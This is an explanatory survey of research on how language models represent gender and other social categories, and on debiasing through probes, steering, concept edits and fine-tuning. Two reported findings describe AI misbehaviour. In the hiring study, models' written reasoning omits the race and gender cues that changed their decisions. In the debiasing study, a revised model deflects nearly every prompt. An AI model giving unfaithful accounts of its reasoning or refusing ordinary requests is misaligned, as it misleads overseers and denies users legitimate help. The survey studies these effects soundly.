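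For the third claim, suppose we add a vector *v* to *h*(*x*). This changes the log ratio above by α *v·d*. To make "queen" more likely, *v·d* must be positive. To leave the choice between English and French unchanged, the dot product of *v* with the English-to-French direction must be zero, as must its dot product with the direction for every other concept that can vary independently of gender. *v* and *d* generally differ. Park and colleagues calculate *v* by multiplying *d* by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token weights. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, whether it is French is statistically independent of whether it is male or female.

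Researchers tested LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts and found a common direction for every one except the relation between a thing and its parts. For the text "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a separate test, adding the vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative likelihood of "King" and "king".

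These results support a general concept of gender, but the male-to-female concept uses word pairs like king and queen, whose genders differ by definition. Stereotypes enter through the text, so whether the model distinguishes a queen's gender, which is certain, from a nurse's, which can only be guessed, depends on how earlier layers represent the two. Park and colleagues don't cover those layers.

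The definition also doesn't apply to "stereotype", because no two words differ only in whether one is a stereotype. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes the same point about truthfulness, and adds that one pair of words can represent several concepts at once. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the definition to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a concept as a region bounded by several directions, so a bird is anything on the right side of the boundaries for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Under that view, "queen" and "nurse" could lie on the same side of the boundary for "female" and on opposite sides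 of the boundary for "gendered by definition". Xiong tested the idea on categories such as animals and food, not on gender.

### What a claim about "the" gender concept has to specify

Two critiques from 2026 accept that linear directions exist but argue that researchers have concluded too much from them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. In their version, a feature is linearly represented if a linear formula can predict it from that layer's representations with an average error on that dataset below a stated limit.

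The results depend on the test, how the concept is defined and which layer is examined. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear formulas could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but they could tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces 99% of the time. The theorems about linear directions concern the last layer, yet experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. Some features aren't single directions, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle.

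Studies also use "gender" to mean different things. Park and colleagues studied the change from "king" to "queen" at the last layer of LLaMA-2. The gender bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a middle layer and concerned sentences about nurses. Both results are sound, but neither supports the other, and together they don't show that any one model has a general concept of gender that covers both.

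A more direct test would be to fit a linear formula for gender on pairs like king and queen, then apply it unchanged to nurses and surgeons, to bedtime stories and to German sentences in the same model. If the formula still worked, that would be good evidence for a shared direction. Success with a new formula fitted to each kind of text would be much weaker evidence, because each fit could find a different direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related point that, in image models, a linear classifier may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

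The other critique concerns geometry. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that a vector for reading a concept and a vector for changing it are different kinds of object, even though computers store both as lists of numbers. Suppose both are (1, 1), and someone doubles the scale of the representation's first coordinate. The vector for changing the concept becomes (2, 1), while the reading vector has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, although the model's answers haven't changed. A reported angle between two concepts may therefore reflect one training run rather than the model's behaviour.

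Another reason right angles are weak evidence is that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues found that unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their measure, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

Doubling a coordinate and halving its weights leaves every answer the same, but it quadruples that coordinate's contribution to the dot product that determines how far a last-layer correction carries over. Two models could therefore give identical answers but respond differently to the same correction. For the same reason, gender and language can be perpendicular under Park and colleagues' measure and still interfere with each other in training.

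### Gender and sex in 16 models

Most of this research treats gender as a line with "he" at one end and "she" at the other. A nonbinary person can only be placed in the middle of that line, along with words that have nothing to do with gender, such as "table". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), the study behind the Oxford Internet Institute article, examines what this approach leaves out. Hafner and colleagues object, for example, that Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", which ties pronouns to anatomy.

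The researchers gave 16 open models, ranging from 60 million to 71 billion parameters, ten short openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". Five openings used typically male characteristics and five used typically female ones. For each, they recorded the probability of the endings "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". They did not examine the models' representations. In every model the most likely ending was "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama and Mistral models matched the conventional pairing of sex and gender in all ten cases.

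One of their measures compares the same ending after two matched openings:

log P("a woman" | estrogen) − log P("a woman" | testosterone).

A positive value means that the female characteristic makes "a woman" more likely. Most models showed the expected pattern for "a man" and "a woman", and larger models showed it more consistently. For the other five identities, the smaller models leaned slightly towards female characteristics and the larger ones had no consistent pattern.

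A summary score for how strongly each model tied gender to sex rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 3.22 in Mixtral, the second largest. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.89. This score is harder to interpret because it counts six endings as unconventional for each opening, and five of these are the less common identity terms. A model that gave those terms a lower probability after every opening would also score higher, even if it tied men and women no more closely to anatomy.

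The researchers also compared the identity terms with 47 random nouns, such as "courthouse". One T5 model gave all five terms a lower probability than the typical random noun after every opening, and Mixtral did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The researchers took this as a sign that some models have no meaningful representation of these words. The low probabilities don't establish this, because a model can represent a word well and still seldom write it. Examining the representations directly would help to settle the question.

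They found that models link transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness. They gave the models openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and compared the probabilities of 110 illnesses with those after the same opening about "a man". Openings about "a woman" also raised the probabilities of mental illnesses relative to physical ones in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. A correction for the stereotype about women might therefore have nothing to change in the newer models, while their association of nonbinary people with mental illness remained.

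The study used pretrained models, listed under the names of their base versions, so it describes the concept of gender that a correction would start from. The Oxford Internet Institute article presents these associations as what is left after developers' fixes, which the study can't show. The study also didn't test occupations, and all its prompts were in English.

Hafner and colleagues warn that corrections could worsen how a model represents gender. Raters who think of gender as binary may reward answers that present it that way, and training that balances only "man" and "woman" may distort how the model represents people who are neither. Both effects are plausible, but Hafner and colleagues did not test for them in their experiment.

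### From reading a concept to correcting it

Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the representations contain the information, but it may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues describe a collection in which the French texts are mostly about men, so a probe for French partly learns to detect men. A powerful probe may also learn the task from its own training examples and reveal little about the model. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

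Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lee and colleagues treat use as a separate claim, which must be tested by changing the representation and checking whether the answer changes to match. In the bedtime-story study, for example, swapping a representation that revealed the child's gender had no reliable effect. Researchers can test for use more thoroughly by removing or adding directions while the model runs.

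A probe on the original model can't predict whether training will act on the concept, because the probe can succeed by detecting a difference that is tiny compared with everything else in the representation. Comparing the model before and after alignment, as researchers have done for representations of race, can show what one round of training changed.

Suppose the prompts about a nurse and a secretary have a gender coordinate of 0.1, the prompt about a surgeon has one of −0.1, and all three have a quiz-format coordinate of 1. A probe can separate the jobs by gender without error, but when training lowers "she" for the nurse, the secretary's margin falls in proportion to 0.1 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.01, and the surgeon's in proportion to −0.01 + 1 = 0.99. The model has learned to write "she" less in quizzes and has learned almost nothing about gender. Training on the nurse and the surgeon as a pair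 cancels the effect of the format, but the secretary's margin then falls only about a fiftieth as far with each step.

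## Experiments that edit the representation directly

If researchers edit only the gender information in a representation while the model runs, and the answer changes, then the model was using that information, which a probe alone can't show. An edit can also test whether different prompts share a concept. Suppose researchers find a gender direction in short descriptions of people, then remove it while the model reads job applications. If the hiring decisions change as expected, the model uses the direction for both kinds of text.

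Edits can also give misleading results, because a large enough edit in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Careful researchers therefore check that an edit of the same size in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, and that the original edit leaves the model's other abilities intact.

### How steering works

This kind of editing is called steering. The usual recipe starts from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience. A question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. One text in the pair ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient answer. The researcher runs both through the model, records the representation of the answer token at one layer, and subtracts the patient one from the impatient one. The average over *N* such pairs is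 the steering vector:

*s* = (1/*N*) Σ ( *h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻ ).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, such as topic and format, as pairing the nurse with the surgeon did in the worked example. To make the model more impatient, the researcher adds λ*s* to the representation at that layer each time the model produces a token, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ makes it more patient. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

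Removing a concept takes more care. The projection formula used on word vectors sets the concept's coordinate to zero, but zero may be a value that the model never normally produces. Suppose texts about women average 7 on the gender direction and texts about men average 5. Setting both to 0 removes the difference but also puts every text far outside the usual range. Setting both to the midpoint, 6, removes the difference and keeps the value normal. If *u* is the direction with length 1 and *b* is the midpoint, the edit is

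*h*(new) = *h* − (*h·u* − *b*) *u*.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the midpoint edit on models that decide whom to interview. They gave each model the same real résumés under different names and pronouns, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him), and measured the gap in interview rates between groups. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness. With little other context, these instructions kept the gap between Black and White candidates under about 2 percentage points in all four open models.

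The researchers then added the company's name, the job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Under the same instructions, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the careers page text about diversity made little difference.

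Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement supporting diversity reliably reduced gender bias in hiring. An instruction doesn't change the model itself, so these failures are not evidence against training, but they show that a model can pass a short test of bias and still fail a longer one.

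Karvonen and Marks derived the race and gender directions for the edit from a separate set of short, artificial descriptions of people facing decisions such as hiring or credit. They applied the edit to every token at every layer while the model read the résumés. The gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all of them.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college. Models favoured anonymous candidates affiliated with the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown or Emory, and the edit removed most of this gap. The directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, so the models probably use much of the same representation of race whether the clue is a name or a college.

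The side effects varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
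| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

In the simple setting, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias can't easily explain the rise of 13.5 points in Gemma-3 12B. Closing an 11-point gap by raising the acceptance rate of the disfavoured half of the candidates would lift the average by only 5.5 points. The edit seems to have made that model more likely to accept candidates in general. Setting the coordinates to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

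An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), had less success. It used university admissions decisions to find a set of race directions in a small Gemma model. Editing those directions during hiring decisions cut the bias score by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67. In a small Llama model, the same approach did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings, and Nguyen and Tan concluded that representations of race are specific to the decision task. The two studies used different methods and models of very different sizes, so it isn't clear which difference explains the weaker result.

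Both studies concern the race or gender of a particular candidate. Karvonen and Marks note that their edited models might still hold stereotypes about nurses. Their result is strong evidence that a concept can affect decisions in more than one kind of text, but they did not test whether the same directions control which pronoun a model uses for an unnamed nurse.

### Features linked to bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

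Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested a different way of finding directions. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learned millions of recurring directions, or features, from Claude 3 Sonnet's representations without labelled pairs. Researchers labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it. They picked 29 related to social bias and politics, and added each one to the model's representations at strengths from −20 to 20.

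The model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge stayed roughly stable when any of the 29 features was set between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, the researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%. This feature and one for neutrality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested.

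Other features had side effects. The gender bias awareness feature, which made the model use "she" for the nurse, increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13% when raised from −5 to 5. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 4%. Anthropic pointed out that a feature's label describes the text that activates it, which may not match its effect on the model's answers.

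If steering affects several kinds of bias, they may share a concept of stereotyping, or steering may change how the model answers questions in general. *CogBias* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation, though it studied errors of reasoning, not social stereotypes. It built a direction for each of four families of bias. Steering with a family's own direction lowered that family's bias score by an average of 0.14, and steering with another family's direction lowered it by 0.13.

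Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, identified one such general change. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

score = *a* × (2*p* − 1),

where *a* is the share of questions on which the model picks a group instead of "unknown", and *p* is the share of those picks that match the stereotype. If *p* is 0.8 and *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the score halves from 0.54 to 0.27, although the model's picks are as stereotyped as before.

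Steering Qwen2.5-7B with a direction built from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers lowered its bias score in all 11 categories. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect in the one category where the two were compared. But on a sample of questions whose text contained the answer, steering wrongly switched 21% of the model's choices to "unknown".

On the unanswerable questions about religion, the model picked a group 85% of the time before steering and 49% after. Its bias score hardly changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, so the formula implies that the lean towards stereotypes among those picks, 2*p* − 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.15. Llama-3.2-3B chose "unknown" about as often after steering as before, and its bias score on questions with a stated answer fell in all six categories tested.

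Anthropic's reductions in bias may partly reflect this effect, since a neutrality feature could easily make the model more likely to answer "unknown". Fine-tuning may also change what steering does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

Later work has improved the technique. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that features from sparse autoencoders steer models considerably better than an earlier benchmark had suggested. The paper still describes steering as a controlled form of damage, which makes the method less useful in products.

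### Why steering often fails

Steering that works on average still fails on many individual prompts. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested each on 500 new questions. Averaged over all the behaviours, steering moved the answers in the intended direction, but on about a third of the individual questions it moved them in the opposite direction. For single behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

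Steering worked best when the differences between paired texts pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both, but (1, 3) and (1, −3) mostly cancel, and their average, (1, 0), is close to neither. Braun saw this cancellation in the model. A typical single difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Steering also worked better when the two groups of representations overlapped less along the steering vector.

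*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) combines these ideas in one ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread within the two groups. Across six newer models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers. In simulated data where the true direction was known, the ratio closely tracked how near the steering vector was to it. Steering may therefore often fail because the researcher has found the wrong direction. However, the simulated data was built with a right direction, and some behaviours may not have one.

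Changing the texts used to build the vector doesn't reliably help. Braun tried seven ways of writing them, including adding instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly better. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found larger differences on tasks such as adopting a persona or refusing a request. Average success ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on whether the vector came from the prompt, the answer or both, and on which tokens the researchers used.

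How well steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's own output layer to representations from earlier layers and recorded how often this gave the right word. Across 24 simple concepts, the best result at any layer strongly predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a flexible probe could find facts such as which country Paris is the capital of, but the output layer could not. Steering had no effect in those layers and worked only in later ones.

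A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept or doesn't use it. For example, swapping the child's gender may have left the bedtime stories unchanged because the researchers chose the wrong layers. Successful edits also have limits that matter for transfer. Braun cites earlier work in which steering vectors became less effective when the prompts differed from those used to build them.

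### What a successful edit changes inside the model

Steering may produce the intended answer without changing the concept as the model normally represents it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the model's own behaviour on two tasks, translating words into Spanish and putting verbs into the past tense. They measured how much the representation changed when the prompt contained correct examples of the task instead of scrambled ones. The steering vectors that worked were 26 times as large as this normal change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen. Steering at the normal size did almost nothing. The larger vectors seem to have produced the right words by putting the models in a state they don't usually enter.

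Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its representation of the state halfway through. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. A similar test for gender would edit the model's representation of a nurse's gender early in a story and check whether later pronouns, names and titles all matched the new gender.

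Results on gendered words show why such a test is needed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector in Llama-2-7B made words of the opposite gender more likely in 93% of cases. But the information about the original gender remained, as it did in the edited word vectors. New probes could identify it 99% of the time, up from 78% before the edit, probably because the researchers pushed male and female cases in opposite directions, so the direction of the push indicated the original gender.

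The hiring edit is less open to this objection. It moves representations to a midpoint between two normal values instead of pushing them far outside the usual range, and it reduced bias in texts quite unlike those used to find the directions. It is the best evidence here for the first two steps of the argument, that models have general concepts and that different prompts activate them.

The step about training needs separate evidence, because the researcher chooses which direction to change in a steering experiment, while the examples and the model's existing representations determine the change in training. In the earlier example, training on the nurse taught the model almost nothing about gender because the quiz format far outweighed it. Setting the gender coordinate to its midpoint would make the nurse and surgeon prompts identical, so the model would have to treat them the same way. An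 edit could therefore work perfectly on a concept that feedback training would barely affect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared steering with fine-tuning on the same six models. It measured how strongly each model preferred standard American English to African American English. Steering reduced this preference by 7% to 21%, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added parameters, reduced it by 3% to 10%. LoRA therefore left some bias that steering could remove, although most of the preference remained after either method. Preference training may behave differently from LoRA.

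## Experiments that train on one social bias and test on others

Researchers can't choose exactly which concept training will change, so they measure its effects afterwards. One way is to correct a model's assumptions about gender and then test its assumptions about religion, race or age. Its biases in those areas should shrink too if training weakened a general tendency to stereotype, but stay the same if it changed only what the model associates with women and men. They could also grow, because a model may use some of the same parameters for several social groups, and examples about gender give it no feedback about the other groups.

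Most of these studies use two sets of English sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 sentence pairs in nine categories of bias. StereoSet gives three possible continuations of a sentence. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) gives the example "My neighbor is Hispanic", followed by "He doesn't speak English" (the stereotype), "He went to college and is a teacher" (the anti-stereotype) or "Dogs have funny tails" (unrelated). On both tests, the stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence than to its counterpart, so an unbiased model should score 50.

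### Teaching a general response to bias

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, turned five techniques for reducing prejudice in people into short procedures for a model. One is stereotype replacement, in which the model identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence. A typical training example describes a company that won't promote non-binary employees to management. The target answer follows the three steps and concludes that leadership depends on skill and experience. None of the steps is specific to one group, so a model that learns the procedure from examples about gender could apply it to religion.

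To test this, the researchers used gender as the only training category for Llama-3.1-8B. Bias in the other categories fell by up to 14.8%, and all five techniques helped. (The paper also gives the 14.8 as percentage points, which would be a much larger change.)

The full method also has a second part, in which the model revises its answer after receiving one of the procedures and a warning that the input may contain bias. The table separates the two parts for the same model after training on all nine categories. Each figure is the fall in bias in percentage points, so a negative number means more bias. WinoBias, like Winogender, tests how a model matches pronouns to occupations.

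| Test | Training alone | Revision alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.7 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| StereoSet | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | −0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| WinoBias | 1.5 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| Winogender | −3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Training alone changed little in this model. It made all six scores slightly worse in the larger Llama-3.3-70B and had no clear effect on Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the reduction in bias came from the revision step, whose instruction applies to any kind of stereotype. The lower bias in untrained categories is therefore probably due more to this instruction than to anything the model learned from the gender examples.

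Revision also made the model less willing to answer. GPT-5.5 rated 50 open-ended completions from each version for harm (0 to 6) and for refusing or deflecting (0 to 2). Training and revision together cut harm from 0.96 to 0.10 but raised deflection from 0.10 to 1.94, so the model was avoiding nearly every prompt. Training alone cut harm only to 0.76 but left deflection at 0.10.

Two years earlier, much of the same group had reported far stronger transfer in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024). They drew on the contact hypothesis, the idea that friendly contact between groups reduces prejudice. They trained LLaMA 2 13B, now an old model, on questions such as whether to collaborate with deaf students on a project. Some questions began by describing a good or bad experience with the group. The training covered six categories, including ability, age and gender,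 and the tests covered seven others, including race, religion and made-up group names. Biased answers fell in all seven, in one case from 36% to 2%.

But a model could pass this test without considering the group. The researchers counted "yes" as the unbiased answer to every question about including people and "no" to every question about excluding them, even after a bad experience, so the right answer depends only on the verb. That would explain why the training carried over so easily, even to groups that don't exist.

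The training carried over less well to questions with different answer words. After training on yes-or-no questions, the model gave biased answers to 5% of likely-or-unlikely questions that had no background, down from 50%. For mostly-or-rarely questions, the share fell from 47% to 18% without background but stayed at about 50% when the prompt described an earlier experience. The starting figures are hard to interpret because half the questions used a positive verb and half a negative one, so a model that always gave the same word would score exactly 50%.

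The researchers also tested BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them. The model trained on six categories answered correctly 43% of the time, up from 36%. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%. Its accuracy fell slightly for age and disability, which the training had covered, but rose from 35% to 45% for nationality, which the training had not covered. This pattern suggests a general change in how the model answers questions, similar to the change seen when steering made models choose "unknown" more often.

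### Changing associations directly

Researchers can also train a model to treat groups alike without teaching it a procedure. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, wrote prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a woman or a man who often appears in a hospital, and compared the model's predictions for the person's job. Their training loss is

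(1/*n*) Σ KL( *p*ᵢ ‖ *p̄* ),

where *p*ᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for group *i*, *p̄* is the average over all *n* groups, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives "nurse" 80% and "doctor" 20% for the woman, and the reverse for the man, the loss is 0.19. It falls to zero when the two predictions match, whatever they are.

Lan and colleagues corrected only gender and race bias, in five older models that fill in blanks. Three were English and two were French, each corrected in its own language, so this doesn't test transfer between languages. In the seven other CrowS-Pairs categories, 26 of the 35 scores moved closer to 50, which indicates no bias, and nine moved away. The average distance from 50 fell by about half in the trained categories, from 6.3 to 3.0 points, and by about a fifth in the untrained ones, from 12.0 to 9.7. Some individual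 scores changed much more, and in CamemBERT, one of the French models, the disability score rose from 62 to 77.

This is better evidence of transfer than the revision results, because the models received no debiasing instruction during the test. But a model that chose at random would also score 50, and the loss would reach zero if the model ignored the prompt. Scores on general language tasks hardly changed, which suggests the training did no serious damage. They don't rule out milder damage, because the researchers trained these models further on each task before testing them.

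Other attempts to change associations have backfired. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two methods removed a bias direction from the representations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. A third added an instruction to the prompt. The fourth, BiasEdit, trained small networks to adjust the model's parameters so that the stereotype and anti-stereotype became equally likely. Each run targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers then measured all four with an overall score:

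score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50.

*S* is the stereotype score. *L*, the coherence measure, is the percentage of items for which the model prefers at least one of the two relevant sentences to the unrelated one. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72.

The methods significantly improved the targeted category in 20.6% of the 160 runs and significantly worsened an untargeted category in 31.5% of the 480 remaining tests. Bias didn't necessarily grow in all of those tests, because a fall in *L* alone lowers the score. If *L* falls from 90 to 80 while *S* stays at 60, the score drops from 72 to 64. In many runs, though, the stereotype score fell in the targeted category and rose elsewhere.

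Most of these methods also did poorly on the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, but the other three did so in only 35% to 45%. When a correction fails on its own category, its effect on other categories is weak evidence about how far a successful correction would carry over. Only BiasEdit changed the models' parameters, so the other results don't directly concern training.

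Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions, followed by gender. Chand and colleagues suggest that Western texts tie religion closely to ethnicity, gender roles and certain jobs, so a change to any of these also affects religion. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that some categories had few test items. Their test had 976 items on race and 827 on profession, but only 242 on gender and 78 on religion, so one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points and the race score by 0.1. Small sample sizes may be enough to explain the larger side effects for religion and gender. In the study by Lan and colleagues, the religion score moved towards 50 in all five models.

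Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, reported no such damage from a method that leaves the main model unchanged. They trained one small model on a few hundred stereotypical sentences from Reddit and another on anti-stereotypical ones. At each word, they added the difference between the small models' scores to the main model's scores. When they used small models trained on sentences about race to correct gender or religious bias, that bias didn't get worse. This makes harmful side effects look avoidable, but the experiment doesn't test what would happen if the main model were trained on the same sentences.

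### Problems with the benchmarks

A correction can appear to work on one test of a bias but not on another test of the same bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained models on StereoSet and tested them on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One method was a version of counterfactual data augmentation that trained on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences, whereas the technique normally uses copies of a text with the gendered words swapped. Their own method, BiasUnlearn, also lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences and penalises changes to unrelated predictions. If a category's stereotype score falls below 50, BiasUnlearn swaps the two sets of sentences to avoid creating the opposite bias. The table shows stereotype scores for religion.

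| Model | StereoSet: before | Anti-stereotypes only | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs: before | Anti-stereotypes only | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 63 | 52 | 49 | 72 | 66 | 48 |
| GPT2-large | 62 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 71 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 57 | 45 | 51 | 70 | 71 | 51 |
| Llama3-8B | 65 | 56 | 50 | 74 | 51 | 52 |

Training on anti-stereotypes alone reversed Mistral's religious bias on StereoSet but slightly increased it on CrowS-Pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that this method generalises poorly to other datasets and categories. The results do show that a correction can fail to carry over to new sentences about a category it covered. But they can't show whether a correction for gender would carry over to religion, because the training covered gender, profession, race and religion together. BiasUnlearn did much better, at least on another test that also compares the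 probabilities of two sentences.

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests define their categories differently. Liu and colleagues point out that StereoSet divides race by nationality and CrowS-Pairs by skin colour. So a correction that carries over from "race" on one test to "race" on the other has reached a somewhat different category, and a failure to carry over may be less surprising than it seems.

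The sentences cause problems too. "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher" differ in length and subject, so a model might prefer the first for reasons unrelated to Hispanic people. A better test would keep the sentences and change only the group. Chand and colleagues also mention critics who found grammatical errors and harmless "stereotypes" in StereoSet. Lan and colleagues add that some associations are accurate, such as expecting to find Christians in churches. A model that scores 50 on those items has lost some knowledge.

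A score of 50 can also hide strong preferences that cancel out, and a large fall in the score isn't always an improvement. When Raj and colleagues put a worked example of bias reduction in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 65 to 21. The model now preferred anti-stereotypes more strongly than it had preferred stereotypes.

### Why debiasing prompts leave the pattern in place

A model's original bias strongly predicts its bias when it is prompted to do a task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured this with WinoBias sentences, each of which contains two occupations and a pronoun. They first recorded which occupation the model gave a higher probability as a continuation, then asked it to choose between the two in a multiple-choice question. An occupation's bias was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun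 and with a female one.

Across 40 occupations, the two measures of bias correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. On BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The models probably use much of the same information in both formats, so a correction to that information should affect both. But the two WinoBias tests used the same sentences, and the researchers don't claim that one bias causes the other.

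The correlation can also be high when the size of the bias changes. If the bias for every occupation halved, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% in the multiple-choice format, but the correlation was 0.94.

The researchers then tried several debiasing prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B.

| Added to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
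|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| A request to explain the stereotypes involved | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| A first round with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statements such as "most flutists are men" | 9.3% | −0.47 |

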